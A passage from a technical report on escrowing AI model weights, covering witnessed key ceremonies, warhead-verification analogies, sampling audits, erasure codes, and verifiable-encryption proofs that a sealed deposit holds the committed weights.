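The best-known witnessed ceremonies protect the Domain Name System, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can check its answers, and those signatures all lead back to one root key. Since 2010 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, has used that key in public ceremonies, normally four times a year, alternating between a vault in Virginia and one in California.

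Fourteen volunteers from the internet community, seven for each site, control access to the smart cards that switch on the device containing the key. At least three must take part. ICANN's staff follow a published script line by line, reading out the hash of the software and logging the serial number of every tamper-evident bag, while cameras stream the room publicly. To misuse the key, an insider would have to depart from the script in front of these witnesses.

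The witnesses still see only the outside of the device, and they rely on its manufacturer and a testing laboratory for what happens inside. This is acceptable for DNSSEC because computers across the internet check the signatures and would reject any made with the wrong key. An escrowed model gets no such test until its release, so a weight ceremony depends much more on the device working as claimed.

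Practical problems have disrupted the ceremonies. In February 2020 the lock on a safe in California failed, and ICANN postponed the ceremony for several days while locksmiths drilled the safe open. Two months later the pandemic kept most of the volunteers at home. Some mailed their keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video, and the staff signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three. This kept the system running but made the people holding the keys somewhat less independent. Custodians of an escrowed model might face the same trade-off between access and independence, since a crisis that cuts off access to the model may also stop people from travelling.

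### Checking warheads without looking inside

Arms inspectors have worked for decades on a problem very like verifying escrowed weights. They want to confirm that a state is dismantling a real nuclear warhead, but the state can't let them see the design.

Britain and Norway began rehearsing this in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state and the British played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons, so that no real secrets were at risk. The inspectors followed a mock weapon through dismantlement using seals, cameras and radiation measurements. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium. The two countries jointly built an information barrier to measure it, a detector that hides its readings and shows only a green or red light. In 2010 they swapped roles for an exercise in Britain.

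The exercises suggested that seals and escorts could maintain a chain of custody, meaning good evidence that a container held the same object from one stage to the next. Custody alone could not show that the object had been a warhead at the start. Neither country could easily trust the barrier, either. The host worried that it might leak, the inspectors worried that someone had rigged it, and whichever side had it last could have altered it. A machine that seals model weights could also leak or be rigged.

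Another approach is to compare each warhead with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, worked out how to do this without recording the design at all. The inspector sends neutrons through the warhead into an array of detectors. Normally the pattern of counts would give away the shape and materials, so the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with the negative of the pattern it expects:

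preload_i = N − m_i

Here m_i is the count that detector i should receive behind a genuine warhead. Afterwards every detector should show about N counts, whatever the warhead's design. If N is 5,000, random variation is about 71 counts, or 1.4%. The host must randomize the preloads in the same way, so that the variation doesn't reveal the design either.

A host with a fake warhead could try loading the detectors to match the fake. The host must therefore prepare two sets of detectors that it claims are identical, and the inspector decides which goes behind the template and which behind the warhead under test. Half the time, the doctored set ends up behind the template and a pattern appears, exposing the cheating. A cheating host would get through ten independent rounds about once in a thousand attempts.

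The 2014 paper relied on simulations. In 2016 Philippe and colleagues built a version and used it to tell apart different arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. Both show only that an object matches a template, so inspectors still need a template they know is genuine. The usual suggestion is to take it from a deployed missile that the inspectors choose at random, since a state would presumably not arm its missiles with fakes. Choosing a server at random follows the same logic, though a developer can change a server's output in seconds, much faster than a state can rearm its missiles.

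### Weights can be copied and warheads cannot

Weights are easier to compare. Checking that two hashes match replaces the neutron beam and the detectors, with no statistical noise and no need to allow for small differences in manufacture.

Custody offers less assurance for model weights than for warheads. A warhead is a single object, so inspectors who keep it in view know that nobody else has it. Witnesses who follow a disk from the server to the vault know where that disk has been, but not whether other copies exist. Likewise, a state that recovers a stolen disk cannot know whether it was the only copy. Inspectors also have a fair chance of noticing someone swap one heavy object for another, whereas a computer can swap files with no visible sign while they watch it.

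Copying does have advantages for an escrow. A depositor that hands over its real model still has it, so it gives up less by being honest than a nuclear-armed state does by dismantling its weapons. The custodians can also keep as many copies of the ciphertext as they like.

### Guarding the deposit

A tamper-evident seal is meant to show that someone has opened a container. Roger Johnston's teams at Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories spent years attacking seals and found that a practised person could defeat most of them within minutes, using ordinary tools. A defeated seal matters little for the ciphertext, because the custodian can rehash it to detect any change. The key shares are more exposed, because a thief could copy one without altering it and no hash would reveal the theft. The custodians should therefore spend their money on better seals, alarms and guards for the smart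 cards that hold the shares.

Storing the ciphertext at several sites protects against fire, decay and a government that orders its own custodian not to cooperate. If each of three sites had a 5% chance of losing its copy before release, and the losses were independent, the chance of losing all three copies would be 1 in 8,000. The losses might not be independent, for example if all three sites used the same faulty model of disk.

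Custodians should also rehash the whole ciphertext regularly, perhaps every three months. The beneficiary can't fully rely on checks over a network, because a custodian that has lost its copy could fetch the requested shards from another site, so there might be only one copy where there appear to be three. An inspector could detect this by visiting each vault and disconnecting it from the network before the check. When disks wear out, the custodian can copy the ciphertext to new ones and rehash it without anyone accessing the key.

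### Moving the weights

At least one developer has reportedly delivered frontier weights by hand. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* announced a plan to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that the three American nuclear weapons laboratories share. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights. The passage, which van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong, is a journalist's secondhand account. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August 2025 that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network, but did not describe how the weights got there.

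The delivery is a precedent only for transporting weights. Los Alamos could load the model on arrival, and its scientists began using it at once, so a corrupt or incomplete copy would soon have been obvious. Moving weights takes some paperwork even between friendly institutions. Sandia Lab News (2025) describes how the same three laboratories put their rules for transferring weights into one memorandum of understanding to build a shared model called Chandler.

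In an escrow, the courier would carry only ciphertext. The custodian hashes it on arrival and compares the root with the signed record. The key shares should travel separately, with different couriers, so that no single theft yields a usable model.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, would make physical transport the normal way to move weights. It aims to resist the most capable state attackers, which it compares to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that each occupy a single building and have no direct network link to one another. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Each organisation sets its own limit; at 100 kilobytes a second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take almost four months. Transfers too large for the limit have to go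 on encrypted physical media.

The draft also requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. It calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on network links between buildings, in case one has a flaw. A depositor could similarly encrypt the deposit twice with independently written software, though this would give the custodians a second key that they could lose.

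A sealing ceremony would be hard to hold in such a building. Foreign witnesses could enter only under continuous escort, and Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras, microphones and wireless devices from these areas, which rules out a live stream like ICANN's. Only software that the depositor has tested and signed could access the weights. Computers bought from an ordinary dealer would first have to pass the depositor's hardware checks, which would give the depositor unsupervised access to them. The depositor could build a small second enclave just for sealings and carry the weights there on encrypted disks. But the witnesses would then have to start with a disk that the depositor's staff had brought in, and would no longer see the weights being copied from the serving cluster.

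## Opening a random sample of the deposit

Witnesses to a sealing have to trust the machine that does it, so spot decryption tests the machine's work afterwards. The key holders decrypt a few randomly chosen shards, and inspectors check that each one contains the weights the depositor committed to. Nobody knows during sealing which shards will be chosen, so a depositor who seals noise cannot prepare good shards just for the inspection. This protocol is an inference from schemes for selling encrypted data and auditing cloud storage.

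### The protocol

For the one-terabyte file, cut into a million shards, an audit could run like this:

1. The depositor signs the plaintext root and the ciphertext root and enters them in a public log.
2. The parties wait for a random number that none of them could have predicted when the roots went into the log. A program they have agreed on turns it into a list of, say, 459 shard numbers.
3. The custodian supplies those ciphertext shards, and the inspectors check each one against the ciphertext root.
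4. The key holders release the keys to those shards. Every shard has its own key, so the rest of the deposit stays closed.
5. The inspectors decrypt each shard, add its salt, and use its membership proof to check it against the plaintext root.

A shard that fails at step 3 points to a storage fault, while a failure at step 5 points to bad sealing or a wrong key. In either case, the parties can seal the model again, which takes an honest depositor little effort.

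The random number must come from a source the depositor can't control. Many protocols derive it by hashing the root, but that would let the depositor cheat here. Changing one shard's salt produces a new root, and therefore a new list of shards, and takes only about 20 hashes. If a fault had a 5% chance of escaping any one list, the depositor would find a list that missed it after about twenty attempts, in well under a second. A suitable source would be a lottery draw or a public service such as drand, whose operators jointly publish a new random number every few seconds. The agreement should specify in advance which draw will be used.

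The depositor might ask to skip a shard because it is especially sensitive. Inspectors should count every refusal as a failure, since a cheating depositor would refuse to open exactly the shards that are bad.

The custodians, not the depositor, should supply the shard keys, so that the audit also tests their shares of the master key. Five custodians can jointly derive a shard key without assembling the master key on one machine.

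*PriME-Deal* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses many of the same parts in a system for selling encrypted files. The seller cuts a file into blocks, encrypts each under its own key, and signs a Merkle root of the ciphertext. If the buyer complains that the file does not decrypt, a program on a blockchain picks random blocks to check, and a seller who cheated forfeits collateral worth more than the price. This audit happens after the seller releases its key, which is too late for an escrow beneficiary. The beneficiary would discover the fault only when it needed the model, and the collateral would not replace the model.

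### How many shards to open

Suppose a fraction f of the shards is bad. A randomly chosen shard is good with probability 1 − f, and k independent choices are all good with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one bad shard is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Solving for k gives the number of samples needed for a chosen level of confidence:

k = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

If 1% of the shards are bad, 299 samples find one with 95% probability and 459 with 99%. The size of the file does not appear in the formula, so a 5.6 TB model needs no more samples than a one-terabyte model. (The formula allows the same shard to come up twice. Ruling out repeats improves the odds slightly.)

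Smaller faults are much harder to find:

| Bad shards in a million | Chance that 459 samples find one | Samples needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 459 |
| 1,000 | 37% | about 4,600 |
| 100 | 4.5% | about 45,000 |
| 10 | 0.5% | about 369,000 |
| 1 | 0.05% | 990,000 |

Zhang and colleagues calculate that ℓ samples from m blocks will catch a cheating seller with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 1/m)^ℓ. This minimum matches the bottom row, where one block is bad. Their claim that detection is overwhelmingly likely holds only if the fault spoils a large share of the blocks, as a wrong key would.

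To be 99% sure of catching a single bad shard, inspectors would have to open 990 gigabytes of the model. They could do that only in an isolated facility that the depositor trusted with nearly all of its weights.

### How a small fault can ruin a model

Losing one megabyte of a terabyte would probably be harmless in most cases. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, only a few of which are active for any given piece of text. They removed ten of DeepSeek-R1's 15,677 experts at random, and its average score on five tests of mathematics, science and programming went from 75.6 to 75.5. This removed far more than a one-megabyte shard, which has only 500,000 weights, because each expert has tens of millions.

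The team then removed ten experts, chosen because they produced extreme values in the model's internal calculations. The average fell to 1.8, and the model solved none of the AIME mathematics competition problems. The same share of a million-shard file would be about 640 shards, and a random sample of 459 shards would miss all of them about three times in four.

Removing a single weight can ruin some models. Researchers already knew that a model's quality depended heavily on about 0.01% of its weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that this is still hundreds of thousands of weights, and they report a handful of "super weights" that matter far more. According to Apple's summary of their work, *The Super Weight*, Llama-7B cannot produce meaningful text without its one super weight, whereas removing thousands of other unusually large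 weights barely affects it. Anyone who has the model can look for super weights by running it once and watching for spikes in its internal values. Apple has published the exact positions for several open models.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models, setting between one and six weights to zero in each. Zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B cut its accuracy on school science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, where guessing would score about 25%. OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly, down from 73.3%, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 10 to 42,000.

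Five other models were unharmed, and Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the effect is not universal. However, they chose the weights in those five by size alone, without looking for spikes, so they may have missed super weights. Wesel (2025) gives better evidence against universality in a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*. He looked for spikes in several mixture-of-experts models, the design that many leading developers now use, and removed the suspect weights. Only Qwen3 lost the ability to write coherent text.

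A single flipped bit can also do serious damage. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, used several methods to search for vulnerable bits, then flipped them one at a time. One method picked 64 bits in Mistral-7B, and flipping any one of 62 of them cut accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test by at least half. The same method found no damaging bits in Gemma-2-2B, though another method found three.

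All these models are open, and most are far smaller than a frontier model, so nobody outside the leading developers knows how fragile frontier models are. But a dishonest depositor does not need a super weight, because it can test its own model for as long as it likes to find the most damaging shard, and it can spoil a whole megabyte at a time.

Even a shard the model barely depends on would cause trouble if the depositor filled it with noise. In bfloat16, one in every 256 random two-byte patterns represents infinity or "not a number", so a shard of noise would contain about 2,000 of them. One such value usually spreads to everything the model calculates from it. The beneficiary could use the Merkle tree to find the bad shard, then set its weights to zero. The random removals from DeepSeek-R1 suggest that the model would then work nearly as well as before, unless it depended on the lost shard.

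Accidental errors usually do less damage than deliberate ones. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers flipped about three in every 10,000 bits at random in OPT-125M, a very small language model. The model collapsed in 26 of 500 trials and stayed close to normal in most of the others. In some of the collapses, one of the flipped bits was enough to cause the failure by itself. Sampling would easily detect errors this common, because every one-megabyte shard would contain about 2,400 of them, but it would almost certainly miss a single error, even one that could make the model collapse.

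Some developers damage models on purpose to make stolen copies useless. *LLA* (2025) describes a lock that uses a small number of secret bits to alter a model. Special circuits in the chip need those bits to undo the change. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues remove the parts of a network with the largest weights, about 5% of the whole, and keep them as the key. Accuracy on an image test with 100 categories fell to 1.02%, about what guessing would give, and returned when they put the missing parts back. They tested this on image models and fairly small language models.

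A depositor could seal a locked model, one that lacks a part it needs to work, and keep that part to bargain with. If the depositor computed the plaintext root from the complete model, removing 5% of the weights would cause at least 5% of the shards to fail the check, and the chance that 459 random samples would all pass is less than one in ten billion. But if the depositor computed the root from the locked model, every sample would match despite the missing weights.

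### Adding redundancy so that small faults do not matter

An erasure code makes a small fault repairable, so inspectors no longer have to find it. It works much like splitting the master key. For example, the numbers 3 and 5 can be the heights of a line at positions 1 and 2, which gives the line heights of 7 and 9 at positions 3 and 4. Someone who stores all four numbers can lose any two, redraw the line from the others, and read 3 and 5 off it.

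A Reed–Solomon code allows the file to be rebuilt even if some shards are bad. The depositor cuts each of the million shards into small pieces, draws a curve through the matching pieces of all the shards, and reads off a million further points. This produces two million coded shards, any million of which are enough to rebuild the file. The depositor builds the plaintext tree over the coded shards before encrypting them. After release, the beneficiary uses the tree to find and discard bad shards, then rebuilds the file from the rest.

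To make the model unrecoverable, a spoiler now has to damage more than a million of the two million shards. Each random sample then has a better than even chance of hitting a bad one, and the chance that 20 samples all miss is:

(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

Inspectors who open 20 megabytes have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing a ruined deposit. Without the encoding, they would have to open nearly the whole file to reach the same odds. Encoding takes extra computing and doubles the deposit from one terabyte to two. A depositor who wanted to save space could add only 10%. A spoiler would then have to damage more than one shard in eleven to ruin the deposit, and inspectors would need 145 samples for the same odds.

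The code has to cover the whole file at once. Storage systems usually apply such codes to small groups of shards, which takes much less computing. But if the depositor expanded each group of 100 shards to 200, a spoiler could destroy a group by damaging just 101 shards. An audit that sampled twenty of the two million shards would have about a one in a thousand chance of detecting this. There are fast algorithms for very large codes, though running one over a terabyte would probably add hours to the sealing.

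### What the code cannot fix

A depositor can defeat the erasure code by encoding the file wrongly. It can commit to the million genuine shards plus a million shards of random numbers in place of the proper extra ones, then encrypt everything correctly except one crucial genuine shard, which it replaces with noise. Twenty samples will almost certainly miss that shard. Any random shards sampled will match the plaintext root, because the depositor committed to them, and checking hashes can't show whether a shard lies on the same curve as the others. On release, the beneficiary will be unable to recover the missing shard from the random ones.

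Blockchain designers faced a similar problem when they wanted small computers to check large blocks of data by sampling. In 2018, Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin proposed letting anyone with a whole block publish a short proof if its encoding was wrong. In an escrow, nobody on the receiving side holds the whole plaintext, so nobody could write that proof before release. Either the sealing machine must encode the data in front of witnesses, or the depositor must supply a cryptographic proof that all the shards fit one curve.

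Coding also does not protect against a depositor who alters the weights before encoding them. If the depositor removes a super weight, encodes the damaged model correctly and computes both roots from the result, every sample will pass and the beneficiary will recover an exact copy of the damaged model. Opening more shards would not help, since there is no mismatch to find. Someone has to run the sealed model or compare it with the one in service to catch the change.

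### What the opened shards reveal

A sample of 459 shards contains about 230 million weights, or 0.046% of the model. Nobody can run the model from these scattered fragments of its layers, but a rival would learn the number format and typical size of the weights from them. The rival could also compare the fragments with published or stolen models, a comparison the salts are meant to prevent.

Auditing 459 shards every three months would open about 1.8% of the file in ten years. If ten beneficiaries each ran their own audits and pooled the shards they opened, they would have about a sixth of the file. With the erasure code and 20 samples per audit, the same ten beneficiaries would collect at most 8,000 shards, equal in size to 0.8% of the weights. However, the code creates a new danger for the depositor, because any million coded shards are enough to rebuild the whole model. The agreement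 should therefore cap the number of shards that anyone may open over the life of the deposit.

Few of those audits are necessary. The ciphertext root fixes the encrypted file, so a deposit that has passed once will still be good years later if the ciphertext has not changed and the key shares still work. Rehashing the ciphertext shows whether it has changed, without opening anything. To let the custodians test their shares, the depositor could add a thousand shards of meaningless numbers at sealing, encrypted under keys derived in the same way as the real ones. The custodians could then open one of these shards at each rehearsal. Several beneficiaries can also share one audit, since all of them can verify how the random number determined which shards were opened.

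The parties still have to decide who sees the opened shards. If many people hold copies of the ciphertext, any of them could read a shard once they had its key, so the key holders should give the keys only to the inspectors. The depositor might prefer to have the shards decrypted by a sealed device, like the information barrier in the warhead exercises, or by a neutral laboratory, but the beneficiary would then have to trust the device or the laboratory. For 20 megabytes of a properly coded deposit, it is probably best to let the beneficiary's inspectors decrypt the shards on their own computers, under a confidentiality agreement, because this reveals very little and lets the beneficiary check the result itself.

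### Testing storage without decrypting anything

Once a deposit has passed, the beneficiary mainly needs to know that the custodian still has it. The custodian could send a random sample of ciphertext shards with their Merkle proofs, but a sample of 459 shards comes to 459 megabytes each time. Two papers from 2007 describe ways to get similar assurance from much smaller responses.

Juels and Kaliski's *PORs* introduced proofs of retrievability, which are meant to show that a client could get its whole file back. The client adds an error-correcting code, encrypts the file, and hides random blocks called sentinels at secret positions. Because encrypted data also look random, the storage provider cannot tell the sentinels from the rest. Now and then the client asks for a few of them. A provider that has lost a large part of the file will probably have lost some sentinels too, and the error-correcting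 code can repair smaller losses. Each sentinel works only once, because a provider that has seen it could keep it and delete everything else. The client therefore has to decide at the start how many tests it will want.

Ateniese and colleagues removed that limit in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* by giving every block a tag that can be combined with other tags. They calculated that checking 460 random blocks would detect the loss of 1% of a file with 99% probability, the same arithmetic as for spot decryption. Because the tags combine, the provider can answer for all 460 blocks in one short reply. The scheme alone shows that the provider has most of the file. Guaranteeing recovery of the whole file also requires an erasure code.

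A later version by Shacham and Waters, from 2008, is simple enough to write down. The client treats each block b_i as a large number and computes a tag for it, using a secret number α and a function F that only the client can compute:

t_i = F(i) + α·b_i

To run a test, the client chooses some blocks at random and sends a random multiplier a_i for each. The provider returns two numbers, one from the blocks and one from the tags:

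μ = Σ a_i·b_i

τ = Σ a_i·t_i

The client accepts if τ = Σ a_i·F(i) + α·μ. A provider that has lost one of the blocks cannot work out the right μ, and without knowing α it cannot invent a wrong μ with a τ to match. (All the sums are remainders after division by a large prime, and practical versions use one tag for a whole group of numbers to save space.)

For an escrow, the beneficiary could compute the tags itself by reading the ciphertext once, without the depositor's help or the key. It could also have the custodian store the ciphertext with a second erasure code. Anyone with the ciphertext can check that encoding, and the ciphertext would still be recoverable if the custodian damaged a few shards. This second code protects only against losses in storage, since it preserves whatever the depositor sealed. A custodian could pass all of these tests while storing a terabyte of encrypted noise,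 so the beneficiary should start them only after the same ciphertext has passed a spot decryption.

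## Proving that the ciphertext holds the committed weights and that the key opens it

Spot decryption reveals some of the weights, can miss a small fault, and depends on the depositor having applied the erasure code correctly. A cryptographic proof can avoid these problems. The depositor publishes the ciphertext with a proof that it decrypts to the committed file under a particular key. The beneficiary can check the proof without seeing any weights, and neither side has to trust a sealing machine. As with a Merkle root, the committed file could still be noise.

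### Verifiable encryption of short secrets

Cryptographers call this verifiable encryption. Takahashi and Zaverucha, in *Verifiable Encryption from MPC-in-the-Head*, describe three roles. A prover encrypts some data, a receiver has the decryption key, and a verifier checks a claim about the data. In an escrow, these would be the depositor, the custodians acting together, and the beneficiary. A secure scheme meets three requirements:

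- Completeness: if everyone is honest, the verifier accepts and the receiver recovers data that satisfy the claim.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing else about the data.
- Validity: if the verifier accepts, the receiver will recover data that satisfy the claim, even if the prover tried to cheat.

The main example in the paper is a small version of the escrow problem. Companies keep important keys in tamper-resistant devices and back them up by having one device encrypt a key for another. The administrator cannot tell whether the backup would load. Loading it as a test takes a lot of work if the second device is in another building, and it puts the key in one more place where someone could steal it.

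In Takahashi and Zaverucha's scheme, the prover splits the secret into, say, three numbers that add up to it, and encrypts each one separately. The prover then simulates three imaginary parties, each with one of the numbers, who jointly check the claim. The verifier picks two of the parties and sees everything they did. The third number stays encrypted, so the verifier cannot work out the secret, but the receiver can decrypt that number and add up all three. A cheating prover might pass one round, so the prover repeats the procedure. Using 16 repetitions with 256 imaginary parties, Takahashi and Zaverucha encrypted a 16-byte key for AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, in about 67 milliseconds, with a proof of 22 kilobytes.

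This method works well for a key but badly for a terabyte of weights. Each repetition includes a number as long as the secret, so 16 repetitions would turn one terabyte into at least 16 terabytes. The depositor could instead encrypt only the AES key this way, but would then have to prove that this key turned the committed weights into the ciphertext. AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and a terabyte contains 62.5 billion of them. The fastest setting that Takahashi and Zaverucha tested took about 12 milliseconds per block, so one machine would need about 25 years to process them all. That estimate excludes the time needed to prove that the blocks match the plaintext root.

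### Committing to the weights as a curve

Faster methods use a polynomial commitment instead of a Merkle root. The depositor packs the weights into large numbers, 15 weights to each, then finds the polynomial φ for which φ(0) is the first number, φ(1) is the second, and so on.

Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg published the best-known polynomial commitment, KZG, in 2010. It relies on elliptic curves, where computing g^x from x is easy but nobody knows a practical way to recover x from g^x on an ordinary computer. Here g is a fixed public point. Before anyone commits to anything, a setup picks a secret number τ, publishes g^τ, g^(τ²), g^(τ³) and so on, and destroys τ. The commitment is:

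C = g^φ(τ)

The depositor can compute C from the published powers without knowing τ. However long the curve, C is one short value, 48 bytes on the elliptic curve that the schemes below use. To show that position i holds the number y, the depositor supplies one more short value:

π = g^((φ(τ) − y)/(τ − i))

Dividing φ(X) − y by X − i leaves no remainder exactly when φ(i) = y. If y is wrong, the quotient is not a polynomial, so the depositor cannot build π from the published powers. A verifier can check the division using only C, π and the published values.

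*BigDipper* (2023), a design for storing blockchain data, states that with this scheme nobody can feasibly find two curves with the same commitment, or open one position to two different numbers. It also cites a commitment time of about 100 milliseconds per mebibyte (MiB, slightly over a megabyte) on a 12-thread Apple laptop chip. At that rate, committing to a terabyte would take about 26 hours, compared with less than an hour for hashing it.

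Hash checks cannot detect false redundancy in the erasure code, but a KZG commitment rules it out. The commitment fixes the whole polynomial, including the values beyond the end of the file that supply the redundancy.

### Verifiable encryption under a committed key

In 2024 Tas, Seres and colleagues used KZG in Fair Data Exchange, a protocol for selling files over a blockchain. A buyer wants to know that an encrypted file is the right one before paying for the key. a16z crypto's *New paper alert*, the team's own summary, calls their solution verifiable encryption under committed key, or VECK. Its parts fit an escrow closely:

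1. The depositor publishes the commitment C to the file.
2. It picks a secret key s and publishes a verification key, vk = h^s, where h is another public point. This fixes s without showing it.
3. It encrypts each number in the file with a method called exponential ElGamal, using a different public point h_i for each position: c_i = h_i^s · g^φ(i).
4. It publishes a proof that every c_i contains the number C fixes for that position, under the key that vk fixes.
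5. The beneficiary checks the proof against C, vk and the ciphertext. After release, it checks that h^s = vk and decrypts.

In the original protocol, the seller reveals s when it collects the payment. In an escrow, the custodians would reveal it when the release condition is met. a16z crypto notes that the seller can reuse its work for other buyers of the same file, so one proof could presumably serve several beneficiaries.

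The proof is slow to make and to check. *Fair Data Exchange at Near-Plaintext Efficiency* (Khabbazian, 2025) uses the team's measurements for a 128-kibibyte file, which were about 40 seconds to make the proof and 34 seconds to check it. A terabyte contains 7.6 million pieces of that size, so one machine would need nearly ten years to prove them all and eight to check them. The encryption also makes the ciphertext 10 to 50 times the size of the file, because the depositor has to split each number into small chunks before encrypting it. Decrypting c_i gives g^φ(i), and the only way to recover φ(i) is to try values until one fits.

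### A cheap mask and a few expensive checks

Khabbazian, who lists proprietary machine-learning weights among the files people might want to sell, reserves the expensive encryption for a small sample. The faster of his two designs works as follows:

1. The depositor extends the file with Reed–Solomon redundancy by reading off further points on the curve. An expansion factor β of 2 doubles the file, and a β of 1.1 adds a tenth.
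2. It hides every number with a cheap mask, which it computes by hashing the key and the position: m_i = φ(i) + H(s, i).
3. It hashes the commitment, the verification key and the whole masked file. The result determines which positions to sample.
4. It encrypts only the sampled numbers with ElGamal, and proves against C that they are correct.
5. It adds a zk-SNARK, a very short general-purpose zero-knowledge proof. This one shows that the masked and ElGamal versions of each sampled number match, and that both use the key behind vk.

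After release, the beneficiary subtracts the masks and uses the redundancy to repair any errors. The sample size is λ/(β − 1), where λ is the security level, usually 128, so β = 2 requires 128 samples and β = 1.1 requires 1,280. The sample size doesn't depend on file size, so the most demanding step takes as much computation for a megabyte as for a gigabyte. Encoding and masking take longer for larger files, but they need much less computation per byte.

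Khabbazian puts the bandwidth overhead at about twofold, down from at least eightfold. Decrypting is also faster, because subtracting a mask involves no guessing.

The sample size looks too small for an escrow if β is 2. It assumes that a cheat has to spoil half the numbers to make the file unrecoverable, in which case the chance of passing 128 checks is (1/2)^128. That is right if the beneficiary knows which numbers are bad. But a spoiled mask leaves no visible sign, and an ordinary Reed–Solomon decoder that has to locate the errors itself can correct only half as many. Spoiling slightly more than a quarter of the numbers would then be enough, and the chance of passing becomes:

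(3/4)^128 ≈ 1 in 10^16

The depositor picks the sample by hashing its own ciphertext, so if an attempt fails, the depositor can change one masked number and try again in private. A single attempt would almost certainly fail, but a state or a company with a large computing cluster could make 10^16 attempts.

This is an inference from the formula, and the remedies are simple. Taking 309 samples would restore the intended odds, and so would a plaintext tree over the extended file, because the beneficiary could use it to locate the errors. The parties could also choose the sample with a public random draw after the ciphertext root goes into the log, as in spot decryption, so that the depositor gets only one attempt. Takahashi and Zaverucha consider odds between one in 2^40 and one in 2^64 acceptable when the verifier is present and tolerates few failures. One in 10^16, or about one in 2^53, is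 within that range.

### Proving a terabyte piece by piece

Low redundancy keeps the deposit small but requires a larger sample, and a zk-SNARK that covers ElGamal encryption at 1,280 positions is slow to make. Kim, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Efficient Fair Data Exchange without In-Circuit Public-Key Operations*, removed ElGamal from the zk-SNARK. They check the sampled numbers directly against the KZG commitment, so the zk-SNARK covers only simple arithmetic. For a 2 MiB file with β of about 1.1, the sender's total computing time fell from 179.6 seconds to 2.75 seconds. The ciphertext was about 1.1 times the size of the file.

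Nobody has published a measurement for anything close to a terabyte, so the times in the last column are calculated. They assume that one machine splits the file into pieces of the size in the second column and proves them one after another.

| Method | Measured time to prove | One terabyte at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original VECK | about 40 s for 128 KiB | 9.7 years |
| Sampled ElGamal, as Kim and colleagues measured it | 179.6 s for 2 MiB | 2.7 years |
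| Kim and colleagues' own method | 2.75 s for 2 MiB | 15 days |

The first row comes from a different team's measurements, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. Larger pieces should help, because the fixed overhead of the sample would be spread over more data. The pieces are independent, so a hundred machines could finish the 15 days' work in under four hours. If the beneficiary needs a second to check each piece, checking half a million 2 MiB pieces would take five and a half days on one machine.

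These costs are tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The software is a greater concern, because an error in a new proof system could lead a verifier to accept a false proof. Kim and colleagues' paper is a preprint, last revised in September 2026. Both sides would want independent experts to review the code, and the beneficiary should write its own verifier.

Small pieces are safe here, unlike small groups of shards under spot decryption, because every piece has its own proof. But the depositor must include the piece's number in the hash that produces each mask. If two pieces had the same masks, anyone could subtract one ciphertext from the other and learn the difference between the two sets of weights.

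### Proving that the shares rebuild the key

The proof ties the ciphertext to s, the number from which vk is computed. The custodians still need to know that their seven shares rebuild s rather than some other number. At a witnessed sealing, they put their cards back in the machine and have to trust its answer. In 1987, Paul Feldman published a way to check this without trusting the machine.

Shamir's method makes the key the height of a curve at zero and gives each custodian the height at another position. Feldman's addition is for the depositor to publish each coefficient of the curve in the same hidden form as vk. If any two shares are enough, the curve is a line, such as 3 + 2x. The key is 3, and custodian number 4 gets 3 + 2·4 = 11. The depositor publishes A₀ = h^3 and A₁ = h^2, and the custodian checks that:

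h^11 = A₀ · A₁^4

The two sides match because the exponents add up: 11 = 3 + 2·4. With real numbers, which have about 77 digits, the published values do not let an ordinary computer find the key. When five of seven shares are needed, the depositor publishes five values, and custodian i checks its share x_i with:

h^(x_i) = A₀ · A₁^i · A₂^(i²) · A₃^(i³) · A₄^(i⁴)

A₀ is h^s, the verification key from VECK. The beneficiary only has to check that the two values match to know that shares passing this test rebuild the key that opens the ciphertext.

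Each custodian can check only its own share this way, so the beneficiary would have to trust the custodians' reports. Publicly verifiable secret sharing removes the need for that trust. The depositor encrypts each share to its custodian's public key and proves that the encrypted number satisfies Feldman's equation. Ordinary verifiable encryption works well here because each share is a short secret. With one of Takahashi and Zaverucha's settings, a secret of this kind takes about a tenth of a second and needs a proof of about 4 kilobytes, so all seven shares would take less than a second.

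The same values can be used to test the custodians later. Anyone can compute h^(x_i) from the five published numbers, and a custodian can prove that it knows x_i by answering a random challenge, without revealing the share or meeting the others. A custodian that has lost its smart card can't answer. The beneficiary could run this test every few months and report any lost shares while at least five remain. A correct answer shows only that the custodian is able to hand over its share, and it might still refuse when the key is needed.

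### Connecting the commitment to a hash

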